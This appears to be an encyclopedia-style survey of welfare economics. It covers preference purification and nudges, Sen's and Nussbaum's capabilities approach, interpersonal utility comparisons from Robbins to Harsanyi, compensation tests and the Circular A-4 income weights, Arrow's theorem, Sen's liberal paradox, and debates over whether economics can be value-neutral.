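This criterion never ranks options in a circle. Suppose it ranked tea above coffee, coffee above juice and juice above tea. Someone offered all three could never choose coffee, because tea is available, or juice, because coffee is, or tea, because juice is. But she chooses something, so the three rankings can't all hold. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other criterion ranks more pairs of options without ever overruling a person's choices.

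However, this approach settles little when choices vary a great deal, and it is often unclear which choices an economist should set aside. In a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose a snack for the following week. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungry, than just after lunch. One might trust the choice made after lunch because hunger did not distort it, or one might say that only a hungry person appreciates what a Mars bar is worth to a hungry person. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar conflict between choices made at different times, and hold that the pattern of choices alone can't resolve it.

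### The search for true preferences

Other economists want a more definite answer. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discuss a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, so she can't avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein think she should arrange the food to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". By this they mean judged by what the customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They call such an arrangement a nudge because it steers people without removing any option.

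Infante and colleagues use Hausman's term "preference purification" for the attempt to recover such preferences. Much of behavioural welfare economics consists of it. In one of their examples, a doctor must treat an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments. The patient's answers don't fit expected utility theory. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed fitting her answers with a model that allows for misjudged probabilities and an extra dislike of losses. The doctor would then set both distortions to zero and choose the treatment that ranks highest in the corrected model. This is sensible if the patient had misunderstood the odds, but if she cared more about avoiding a loss, the doctor has replaced the patient's attitude to risk with one that fits expected utility theory.

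To test the general idea, Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but no limits on his knowledge, attention, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how good the cake tastes and how much healthier the fruit is. If these facts don't settle which is better for him, all things considered, he still feels Joe's inclination to take whatever is in front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. His choices would then depend on the display, as Joe's do.

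Even if a fully rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to rank cake and fruit arbitrarily if nothing he knows favours either, and there would be no reason to call the result Joe's true preference. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this inner agent forms its preferences. They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. A household that picks a more expensive tariff for identical gas and electricity has surely gone wrong, because its choice can be compared with an objective order of prices, but there is no such order for cake and fruit.

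Hausman replied that economists can correct preferences without believing in an inner agent. In *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticised. In a 2025 defence, Fumagalli develops the same reply. He argues that whether a preference is informed and consistent depends on the preference, not on the mental process that produced it, so an economist can test for both without assuming anything about how the mind works. He adds that a range is often enough. For example, an economist can say that the mug is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to the student.

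That seems right, since economists don't need an inner agent and a range rules out many bad policies. But if any answer within the range is equally acceptable, a planner can't use the person's own preferences to choose among them, and nudges work mainly on people whose choices lie within that range. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins (2018) quotes an example from Sunstein himself. Mary prefers a cheap health plan with limited cover if her employer enrols her in it, but prefers an expensive plan with wide cover if she is enrolled in that instead. Either default makes her better off as judged by herself, so the employer needs some other reason to choose between them.

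*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* analyses the conflict as a choice between axioms. An economist may assume that a person's welfare ranking doesn't depend on the context, or that her choices determine what is better for her, but these assumptions contradict each other if her choices change with the context. *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022) finds that those who favour purification agree only that purified preferences are a corrected version of actual ones. Mario Rizzo objected in 2025 that what someone would want in imagined circumstances has only a tenuous link to the welfare of the actual person. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices: how values matter* (2026) continues the dispute.

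### Valuing opportunity instead

Sugden's own solution, in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), is to assess people's opportunities instead of asking which choices are good for them. He holds that everyone can accept that more opportunities are better than fewer. A cafeteria that offers cake and fruit gives Joe more opportunity than one that offers only fruit, whichever he takes, however the counter is arranged, and even if his preferences are inconsistent. Sugden's "responsible" person treats all her choices as her own, even when they conflict, and doesn't ask a planner to protect her from them.

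Sugden's approach avoids the problem of true preferences, but some people want fewer options. A man trying to stop smoking may be glad if the shop near his office stops selling cigarettes. The economist Christian Schubert objected that people have a legitimate interest in limiting their future choices so that they can develop as they wish. Sugden, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, replied that a responsible person can develop too, and that fewer people want to bind themselves than Schubert supposed. The number is an empirical question, and it probably differs between cigarettes and cake. *A neglected topos in behavioural normative economics* makes the friendlier criticism that counting people's options leaves out how they come to choose, which they also care about because they value a sense of agency.

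The economist Crettez examines a more technical difficulty, which is how to compare the opportunity that different menus give. A menu that contains everything on another and something more gives more opportunity. But a menu of tea and coffee can't be compared in this way with a menu of tea, juice and water, since neither contains everything on the other. Counting the items would rank the second menu higher, but it would also rank a shop with ten brands of cola above a shop with bread, milk and eggs. To explain what is wrong with that, we have to say which opportunities matter and why.

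### Capabilities

People in bad conditions may stop wanting better ones, and for this reason Sen specified which opportunities matter. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people have adjusted to what they can get. The political theorist Jon Elster compared people with such preferences to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, the fox is no worse off without the grapes, because he no longer wants them.

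Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5 per cent described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. Sen did not believe the widows were so much healthier, and thought they had learned not to regard their ailments as worth mentioning. They may instead have been unwilling to complain to an official, in which case they had hidden their wants rather than lost them. An economist who relied on their answers would misjudge their health in either case.

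The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for much of her life. The kiln paid women less than men and never promoted women to skilled work. Jayamma did not protest, because she thought this was how things were. The preference satisfaction theory cannot easily explain what was wrong with her situation.

Sen and Nussbaum propose judging people's situations by what they can do and be. Sen used the term "functionings" for the activities and conditions a person achieves, such as being well nourished, being able to read or taking part in the life of a town. A person's capability is her real opportunity to achieve valuable functionings. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be equally undernourished, but the person who is fasting could eat, so she has a capability the other lacks.

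In 1985 Sen wrote a person's functionings as

b = f(c(x))

where x is the goods she has, c(x) is what those goods are useful for, and f is her way of turning their uses into doing and being. If x is a bicycle, c(x) includes transport. Whether she actually gets about depends on f, which differs between someone who can ride and someone who can't, and between a town where women may cycle and one where they may not. Her capability set contains every combination b that she could reach with the goods and the ways of using them that are open to her. Two people with the same income can therefore have very different capabilities, as when one of them needs a wheelchair in a town full of steps.

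Because there are many functionings, someone has to decide how much each counts. Suppose Ann and Bob have the following scores out of 10.

| | Health | Schooling | Average with equal weights | Average with 60% on health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 8 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Bob | 6 | 4 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

Bob is worse off than Ann if health and schooling count equally, but Ann is worse off if health counts for 60 per cent. If w is the weight on health, Ann scores 8 − 5w and Bob scores 4 + 2w, so their ranking reverses when w passes 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

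The rule for combining the scores matters as well as the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two societies of two people each. In the first, one person scores 1 on both attributes and the other scores 2 on both. In the second, each person scores 1 on one attribute and 2 on the other. If we add up each person's scores and consider only whoever is worse off, the second society is better, because the totals are 2 and 4 in the first and 3 and 3 in the second. If we take each person's lower score and add these up, the first society is better, because it gets 1 + 2 = 3 and the second gets 1 + 1 = 2.

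Governments face the same problem when they use the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. The economist Martin Ravallion showed that under the formula the UN adopted in 2010, a poor country's index could rise after a little economic growth even as life expectancy fell, a trade-off that few readers of the rankings would knowingly have chosen.

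Sen responded that we often don't need exact weights. If Ann had scored lower than Bob on both health and schooling, she would be worse off whatever the weights. In the table, if everyone agrees that health should count for between 60 and 80 per cent, they can agree that Ann is worse off without agreeing on an exact figure. He wanted the public to debate the remaining disagreements, so he refused to draw up a fixed list of capabilities. Nussbaum thought this left too much open. She proposed ten capabilities that every government should secure up to a minimum level, among them bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, play and control over one's environment.

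### The charge of paternalism

A philosopher who tells Jayamma that her contentment is a symptom of deprivation seems to claim to know better than she does what is good for her. The philosopher Uma Narayan argued in 2002 that Western writers too readily treat women in other cultures as dupes of tradition. She discussed women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who complained about the veil but also saw what it gained them, such as standing in the community. Such a woman may want other options and still be choosing reasonably among the ones she has, so someone who dismissed her preference as adaptive would misunderstand her.

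Nussbaum's main reply is that governments should provide capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. A person who has enough to eat may still fast, and a woman with the legal right to work may stay at home. If the kiln began to promote women, Jayamma could go on carrying bricks. The reply is strong when a policy only adds an option, and it does not support banning the veil.

The reply that nobody has to use what a list provides is weaker where money is short. If a village can afford a school or a temple, and most of the villagers want the temple, an official who builds the school because education is on a list has overruled them, even if nobody has to attend. Nussbaum accepts compulsory schooling for children in any case, since an adult can't choose much without it. A defender of the list can add that the villagers' vote might not show what the girls of the village would want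 if they had known anyone who went to school. That may be true, and the official could find out by asking women from nearby villages with schools whether they would give them up. Mill used the same test to rank pleasures, and it at least lets people who have lived with a school decide, rather than whoever wrote the list.

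## Comparing and adding up different people's utilities

Villagers asked whether they want a school or a temple will probably disagree. To choose for them, an official may have to judge whether one person's utility, or gain in utility, is greater than another's. Economists call this an interpersonal comparison.

Suppose policy X would give Ann a utility of 10 and Bob a utility of 4, while policy Y would give Ann 7 and Bob 6. The sum is larger under X, 14 against 13. But the unit on each person's scale is arbitrary, as it was for Dora's evenings out. If we double all of Bob's numbers, they still describe the same preferences, including his preferences between gambles, but Y now has the larger sum, 19 against 18. The doubling also reverses the choice of an official who cares only about whichever of the two is worse off.

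| Bob's scale | X (Ann, Bob) | Y (Ann, Bob) | Larger sum | Better for whoever is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 4 | 7, 6 | X | Y |
| Doubled | 10, 8 | 7, 12 | Y | X |
| Raised by 10 | 10, 14 | 7, 16 | X | X |

To use the sum, the official has to know that one unit for Bob is as large a gain as one unit for Ann. To find out who is worse off, the official has to compare levels, such as Bob's 4 with Ann's 10. She can't make either comparison from what Ann and Bob choose.

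### Robbins and Harrod

When Robbins (1932) wrote *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, most English economists, by his account, accepted that moving income from rich to poor raises total satisfaction if it doesn't reduce production. The square-root example that favoured equal incomes has the same form. Robbins granted that a person puts her first pounds to more important uses than her later ones, but he denied that we can infer anything from this about how her last pound compares in importance with somebody else's.

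Robbins considered how two observers could settle a disagreement. If they disagree about which of two goods a man prefers, they can ask him or watch what he does. If they disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than his neighbour gets from £2,000, asking both men won't help, because neither can look into the other's mind. A blood test would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins imagined a visitor who claimed that members of his own caste got ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower one. We could call this view hateful, but we couldn't show that it was false.

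Robbins accepted that governments could treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, and thought this a convenient assumption for designing taxes. He objected only to economists who presented it as a scientific result.

His standard of proof is very high. A doctor can't observe pain directly, but she has good evidence that one patient's broken leg hurts more than another's stubbed toe. People have similar bodies and react to injury in similar ways, so a man who claims ten times the normal capacity for happiness should give some evidence that he is different. This is a good reply for large differences, but it doesn't provide a unit precise enough to justify preferring a total of 14 to a total of 13.

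In 1938 the Oxford economist Roy Harrod objected that Robbins had ruled out too much. His example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain. Repeal made bread cheaper and land less valuable. An economist who says the country gained has to weigh the landlords' loss against other people's gains, and Harrod thought this meant treating individuals as in some sense equal. If economists can't do that, they can hardly recommend anything, since nearly every policy hurts somebody.

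Robbins answered the same year in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted 1997), where he called the practical implications of his differences with Harrod "very slender". He wrote that he began to doubt the utilitarian argument after reading about a Brahmin who told an official in India that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin and was willing to count people equally when giving advice, but he thought the reason for doing so was ethical. He and Harrod could therefore both recommend repealing a tariff while disagreeing about how much of that recommendation was economics.

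### Compensation tests

Other economists hoped to recommend policies without comparing people. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, so nobody has to weigh gains against losses to approve of it. But the criterion can't settle most real choices. It doesn't rank X against Y, because moving to Y hurts Ann and moving back hurts Bob. The repeal of the Corn Laws was not a Pareto improvement, because landlords lost, and neither is freeing slaves if it leaves their owners worse off.

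In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed a way round this, which was to count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. The government could have taxed those who gained from cheap bread and paid the landlords for their lost rent. Kaldor thought that whether it should have done so was a political question on which economists had no special authority. Hicks proposed a related test that counts a change as an improvement if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give it up.

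These tests can give contradictory results. Suppose that in situation A Ann has two loaves and Bob has nothing, while in situation B Ann has one loaf and Bob has a bottle of milk. Ann would rather have a loaf and a bottle than two loaves, and Bob would rather have a loaf than a bottle. If they move from A to B, Bob gains, and he could give Ann the milk. She would then be better off than in A and he would be no worse off, so B counts as an improvement. If they move from B to A, Ann gains, and she could give Bob a loaf. He would then be better off than in B and she would be no worse off, so A counts as an improvement too.

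Both moves fail Hicks's test, because a change passes it only when the reverse change fails Kaldor's. Tibor Scitovsky, who discovered the problem in 1941, suggested requiring a change to pass both tests. Under the combined test, two situations can't each count as better than the other, but three or more can still be ranked in a circle.

The compensation tests also don't require the winners to pay the losers. If the winners do pay, everybody gains and the ordinary Pareto criterion is enough. If they don't, the losers remain worse off, even though they could have been compensated. Hicks hoped that over many such changes most people would win more often than they lost. That is plausible if the losses fall at random, but not if the same people keep losing, as when new roads always go through the same neighbourhood.

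### Willingness to pay

Cost-benefit analysts apply much the same test in money. They estimate what each person would pay to have a policy or to avoid it, and add up the amounts. Suppose an airport must send its planes over one of two districts. In the richer one, 100 households would each pay £1,000 a year to avoid the noise. In the poorer one, 500 households would each pay £100. The totals are £100,000 and £50,000 a year, so the analyst recommends sending the planes over the poorer district, even though they would wake five times as many households there.

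The poorer households may hate the noise just as much, but they have to spend their money on rent. If the richer households gave them £150 each, £75,000 in total, every household could be better off than if the planes flew over the richer district. But the analysis doesn't require this payment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the rich can win such a test because they could easily compensate the losers, even if they never do.

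We can work out the size of the bias if we assume a utility function. If utility is the logarithm of income, another pound adds about 1/y to the utility of someone with income y, so a small utility gain of g is worth about gy pounds to her. A person with ten times the income will pay ten times as much for the same gain. An analyst can cancel this effect by giving each person's pounds a weight that falls as income rises.

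The United States government briefly recommended such weights. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies assess regulations, revised its main guidance on the subject, Circular A-4. Agencies could now multiply the gains and losses of each income group by

w = (y / m)^−1.4

where y is the group's median income and m is the national median. The exponent means that a person's marginal utility falls by about 1.4 per cent when her income rises by 1 per cent. If the national median is $75,000, a dollar counts as $4.66 for a household on $25,000 and as 25 cents for one on $200,000. In 2025 the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* defended weights as a way to make a dollar of impact stand for the same amount of welfare at every income.

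Weights don't always favour regulation. Sidley's *New Circular A4* (2023), a law firm's guide to the changes, points out that many rules cost rich and poor people the same amount. Suppose a rule makes washing machines quieter but raises their price by $200. A household on $25,000 values the quiet at $150, and a household on $200,000 values it at $400. Without weights, the total benefits of $550 exceed the total costs of $400, so the rule passes. Weighting raises the benefits to about $800 and the costs to about $980, so the rule fails.

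Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, describes the objections he raised as one of the government's reviewers. He thought weights would combine two questions, whether a rule is efficient and whether its effects are fair, into one number. He also thought the claim that marginal utility falls with income relied more on what seems reasonable than on evidence, and did not necessarily hold across people, which was Robbins's point. He wanted agencies to show who gains and who loses, and leave the weighing to politicians. The final guidance partly followed this approach by asking agencies to report unweighted results as their primary estimates.

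Separating efficiency from fairness makes sense as long as nobody treats a positive unweighted total as a recommendation. An official who approves every rule with a positive total is also using weights, because she gives every dollar a weight of one, whoever gets it.

Another objection is that weights can justify waste. At a weight of 4.66, a project passes if it costs households on the median income $116,000 and protects a $25,000 house for a family with an income of $25,000. Everyone would be better off if those households gave the family $50,000 instead. That is a good argument for giving the family money, but if nobody intends to, the objection relies, like Kaldor's test, on a payment that won't be made.

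The revised circular applied to rules proposed from March 2024 onward. On 31 January 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), an order requiring the Office to revoke the circular and reinstate the 2003 version. The Office did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In April, the Office's director, Vought, also withdrew the companion guidance for federal programmes, which contained the same weights, and restored a version from 1992 (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025). In February 2026, Cordes described the 2003 circular as still in force.

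Some critics want agencies to stop using cost-benefit analysis for certain rules. In *Reforming regulation*, Leiserson argues that it makes no sense for rules on taxes and government benefits, because the standard method treats money moving between people as neither a gain nor a loss. In 2024 the US Treasury announced measures against a method of tax avoidance used by large partnerships, and expected them to raise more than $100 billion over ten years. When the Trump administration proposed to reverse one of these measures, its analysis counted $163 million of saved paperwork as the only material effect. Because the method counts paperwork but not tax revenue, a rule that collects tax will nearly always seem to cost more than it is worth.

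### Harsanyi's two arguments

Harsanyi accepted that comparing people's utilities was necessary, unlike the economists who tried to avoid it, and looked for a better justification for adding them up. In 1953 he imagined an impartial observer who must choose between societies without knowing who she will be. She has an equal chance of becoming each member, with that person's tastes as well as their income. If she maximises expected utility, she chooses the society with the highest average utility. In the example of Ann and Bob, X gives her an average of 7 and Y 6.5.

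The argument therefore assumes that the observer has an equal chance of being anyone, that she should maximise expected utility, and that she can put Ann's life and Bob's life on one scale. Changing the scale by doubling Bob's numbers makes her prefer Y instead, by 9.5 to 9. Harsanyi thought she could find the right scale by imagining herself with Bob's body and upbringing, since differences in what people enjoy must have causes. On this view, the Brahmin would have to say what about Brahmins makes them ten times happier.

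In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls also imagined people who choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. But he denied that they could assign probabilities to the places they might occupy. He thought they would refuse to gamble with their whole lives and would choose the arrangement that does best for the worst-off group. Rawls measured how well off a group was by its share of things such as income and opportunities, not by its utility. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that always guarding against the worst outcome is absurd, since a New Yorker with a dull job would have to turn down a much better one in Chicago because the plane might crash on the way.

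That is a fair criticism of the rule for everyday decisions, but Rawls had recommended it only for this one. He also had a deeper objection, that utilitarians overlook the separateness of people. If the New Yorker takes a risk for a better job, he is the one who gains or loses. But if a government chooses X, Ann gains and Bob loses, and the fact that Bob might have been Ann does not make up for his loss.

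Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 uses no imaginary observer. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and that a social planner's do too. He also assumed that the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone else is. From these premises he proved that the planner must rank outcomes by a weighted sum,

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

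where u₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is the weight the planner gives it, and so on. (A constant added to the sum would make no difference to the ranking.)

An example shows why the planner can't also care about equality of utility. Suppose she would rather give Ann and Bob 5 each than give one of them 10 and the other nothing. Now suppose she can toss a coin to decide who gets the 10. Ann and Bob each expect 5 from the toss, so both are indifferent between it and 5 for certain, and the planner must be indifferent too. But she values the toss at the average of its two results, and she ranks both below 5 each, so her concern for equality contradicts the premises.

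The theorem doesn't determine what weights the planner should use. If she doubles all of Bob's utilities and halves his weight, her ranking stays the same. She still has to compare Ann's utility with Bob's before she can claim to be counting them equally.

Sen argued that the theorem is not really about utilitarianism because, like Arrow and Broome, he doubted that numbers derived from gambles measure welfare. Suppose w measures how well someone's life goes, but everybody dislikes risk, so the utility u derived from their choices between gambles is the square root of w. One policy gives Ann a welfare of 64 and Bob nothing, and another gives them 25 each. The first has more total welfare, 64 against 50. But the total of u is 8 for the first and 10 for the second, so a planner who gives everyone's u equal weight chooses the second, even though Bentham wanted to maximise total welfare. The objection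 is convincing if we can measure welfare without relying on people's choices between gambles. Otherwise, it is unclear what Sen's w refers to.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to treating the planner like an individual. Suppose two patients, Ann and Bob, equally need the only available kidney. If the planner is indifferent about who gets it, the axioms require her to be indifferent between giving it to Ann outright and tossing a coin. Most people think the coin is fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can treat "Bob dies after a fair draw" and "Bob dies because nobody gave him a chance" as different outcomes, but this again raises Broome's question of which differences may count.

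Broome made the case harder by adding a second lottery in which a coin decides whether both patients live or both die. Each still has an even chance, but now they end up equal. Someone who values fair chances and equal results should prefer this lottery to Diamond's, and Diamond's to simply choosing Ann or Bob. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems quite hard to construct a rule that ranks the options this way.

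Disagreement about the odds creates a further problem. Suppose Ann and Bob can split £100 equally or go to court, where the winner gets £80 and the lawyers get the rest. Each is 80 per cent sure of winning, so each expects £64 and prefers to go to court. If they care only about the money, no single estimate of the odds makes court worth more than £50 to both of them. A planner who always respects unanimous preferences must still send them to court. When beliefs differ in this way, Harsanyi's premises generally can't all hold.

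### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Arrow asked what a society could do with rankings alone. The Marquis de Condorcet described the oldest difficulty in the eighteenth century. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cleo rank three policies as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Y | Z | X |
| Cleo | Z | X | Y |

Ann and Cleo prefer X to Y, Ann and Bob prefer Y to Z, and Bob and Cleo prefer Z to X. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each voter's ranking is transitive. If the three vote on one pair and then vote between the winner and the remaining policy, whoever chooses the first pair decides the result. Z wins if they start with X and Y, and X wins if they start with Y and Z.

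Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that take any set of individual rankings of three or more options and produce a complete and transitive ranking for the group. No such rule, for any finite group of two or more people, meets all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
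- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group always follows.

The condition about pairs, which Arrow called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the least obvious. For example, a voting rule might give an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. If three voters rank X first, Y second and Z third, and two others rank Y first, Z second and X third, Y beats X by 7 points to 6. If those two then move Z to the bottom of their lists, X beats Y by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Voters can exploit this by lying about how they rank an option that has no chance of winning.

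The theorem requires a rule that works for every possible set of rankings, so it may not apply to a group whose members' rankings are alike in certain ways. If all the options lie on one line, such as low, medium and high spending, and everyone prefers options nearer to her own favourite, the majority's preferences never form a circle. But people dividing a fixed sum of money rarely agree in this way, since each wants a larger share. Anyone who merges several people's rankings into one faces the same problem, including AI developers who combine the judgements of different raters.

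Sen showed in 1970 that certain kinds of additional information about utility can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Knowing the strength of each person's preferences on her own private scale isn't enough. The table of Ann's and Bob's utilities suggests why, since doubling Bob's scale reverses which option has the higher total. If the official knows that their units are equal, she can use the sum, and raising all of Bob's numbers by 10 doesn't change her choice. If she can compare their levels, she can favour whoever is worse off, even if she knows nothing about units. Both rules then meet Arrow's other conditions. But Robbins thought no one could verify these comparisons between people.

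Another way to escape Arrow's result is to compare what people have instead of how satisfied they are. Ann might say that her present share of goods is as good to her as 60 per cent of everything the two of them own, while Bob says that his is as good as 40 per cent. On this measure Bob is worse off, and nobody has to measure his satisfaction to find that out. The comparison uses only rankings, but it breaks Arrow's condition about pairs, because it depends on how Ann and Bob rank bundles that neither of them will receive. Paul Samuelson and others defended this general approach against Arrow. It seems reasonable for dividing an inheritance, but less so if Bob is ill, since he may need more than an equal share to live as well as Ann does.

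### The liberal paradox

In 1970 Sen also found a conflict between respecting unanimous preferences and respecting private choices. His example concerned two men, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel banned in Britain until 1960. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good, but he would rather read it himself than have it go unread.

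If what a man reads is his own business, "nobody reads it" is better than "Prude reads it", because only Prude's reading is at stake and he would rather not read it. Likewise, "Lewd reads it" is better than "nobody reads it", because Lewd would rather read it. But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it". These three judgements are circular, so whichever outcome society chooses, another is better by one of these standards.

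Sen proved that the conflict is general. Any rule that works for every set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, and gives at least two people each the final say over even one pair of options will sometimes produce a circle. The proof doesn't use Arrow's condition about pairs, so dropping that condition doesn't remove the conflict.

Nozick answered that rights limit the options society may rank and are not themselves part of the ranking. Each man decides what he reads, and society ranks only the options that remain. This protects private choice, but it can lead to a result that both men like less than another. Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, although both would have preferred Prude to read it.

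Sen concluded instead that the reasons behind a preference can affect how much it should count. Prude ranks "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it" only because he wants to control what Lewd reads, and Lewd shares that ranking because he similarly wants to improve Prude. If both had wanted a new bridge to get to work, their agreement would be a much better reason to build it.

Other writers suggested that the two men could sign a contract in which Prude agrees to read the book and Lewd agrees not to. Sen doubted that a liberal would welcome this. Prude would still rather not read the book and Lewd would still rather read it, so each would be tempted to cheat, and somebody would have to check that Prude was actually reading.

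## Whether economics can be neutral about values

An economist who discounts Prude's preference because of the motive behind it is making a moral judgement. Robbins thought that economists should keep such judgements out of their science, and his 1932 essay is still the best-known argument that economics can and should be neutral about values.

### Scarce means and given ends

Many English-speaking economists of the time defined their subject as the study of the causes of material welfare. Robbins objected that this definition left out much of what they studied. Orchestra players earn wages although music isn't material, and a worker may spend his wages on bread or a theatre seat. A general who is short of steel has an economic problem, yet Edwin Cannan, who held the older view, had called the political economy of war a contradiction in terms because war doesn't cause material welfare.

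Robbins held that people have an economic problem when they want several things, lack the time or resources to get them all, and could use what they have in more than one way. He defined economics as the study of behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". On this definition, the ways people pursue their ends can be economical or wasteful, but the ends themselves are not economic.

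This limits what an economist can say as an adviser. If a government wants to satisfy consumers' demands as fully as it can, she can call a tariff on wheat wasteful because it raises the price of bread. If the government wants to grow food at home in case of war, the higher price isn't enough to condemn the tariff. She can only work out what the security will cost and whether another policy, such as storing grain, would provide it more cheaply.

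Robbins was happy for economists to speak about ethics. He compared them to botanists, who may have opinions about how to lay out a garden even though those opinions don't come from botany. He also wrote that "equilibrium is just equilibrium", and he didn't think economics showed that market outcomes were good.

Robbins hoped the separation would also help people agree. He imagined a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would never agree on whether charging interest is wrong, but they might agree on what happens when a state controls the interest rate, "with Lenin perhaps dissenting". Robbins thought that when people disagree about ends, they can only fight or live and let live.

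Lionel Robbins's one concession was that economics is useful only to people who think it desirable to choose with knowledge of what they are giving up, a belief he called an ultimate valuation. This barely weakens his case for neutrality, since almost everyone who consults an economist already wants that knowledge.

Robbins believed he was stating what most economists already thought. But according to Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, most responses to Robbins's essay in academic journals were hostile, and many of the critics had understood him perfectly well.

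### Weber's argument and Hume's

Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, finds two arguments in Robbins's essay. One, from the German sociologist Max Weber, is that a researcher can and should study which means would achieve a person's end without judging whether the end is worth pursuing, much as a chemist can work out what dose of poison kills a rat without judging whether the rat should be killed.

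Mongin objects that economists reason from preferences and constraints, not from ends to means, and that a list of ends is not a preference. Robbins's example was Robinson Crusoe, who wants to fence his land and keep good fires but doesn't have enough wood for both. These two ends don't determine how to divide the wood. We also need to know how Crusoe ranks combinations, such as a long fence with a small fire and a short fence with a large one.

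Crusoe can supply the ranking himself, but a finance minister who asks for a better tax system that raises the same revenue has not supplied one. The economist therefore has to construct it, for instance by deciding how a tax saving for poor families compares with one for small firms. Mongin argues that the economist makes value judgements in doing this, and he thinks she makes another by requiring the ranking to be transitive.

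This is a good objection to the idea that the economist only finds the means to an end her client has chosen. But she could return to the minister with several tax systems and ask him to rank them, or show him how the best system changes as he gives more weight to poor families. That would take longer but preserve much of the neutrality Weber wanted.

The other argument is Hume's principle that factual statements alone never imply a statement about what ought to be. "Unemployment is 9 per cent" doesn't imply that the government should reduce it, unless we add that a government should reduce unemployment when it is that high. Robbins concluded that one can place economics and ethics side by side but not logically combine them.

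Mongin replies that Hume's principle only prevents economists from deriving moral conclusions from purely factual premises. They can still include a value judgment among their premises, such as "we should try to maintain full employment", and work out what follows. Mongin borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Pigden to show that the principle has little to do with morality. Apart from trivial exceptions, nobody can deduce a conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention hedgehogs, but this is not a reason to exclude hedgehogs from zoology.

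Mongin thinks that Robbins needed a further premise, that people can't discuss values rationally. Some philosophers in the 1930s held a view of this kind called emotivism, which says that moral statements only express the speaker's feelings or attitudes. Robbins came close to it when he wrote that a disagreement about ends is "a case of thy blood or mine". Few philosophers now accept that moral questions are beyond rational discussion, and people do change their minds about them after hearing arguments.

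A more modest separation has better support. In 1891 John Neville Keynes, the father of John Maynard Keynes, argued that economists would learn more about causes, and eventually be more useful, if they studied them apart from practical demands. A reader can then check an estimate of unemployment without sharing the author's politics. This argument supports having two branches of economics, one about causes and one about what would be better, whereas Robbins wanted to exclude the second. Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson also opposed utilitarianism but kept the second branch. They regarded the claim that Pareto improvements are good as a value judgement that economists should study.

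### Whether policy disputes are about facts

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman judged that disinterested citizens in the West, and especially in the United States, disagree about economic policy mainly because they predict different consequences. If he was right, better predictions from neutral economics would settle most of these disputes without anyone changing their values. His example was minimum wage laws. He thought their supporters and opponents both wanted everyone to earn a living wage, but disagreed about whether the laws would bring this about.

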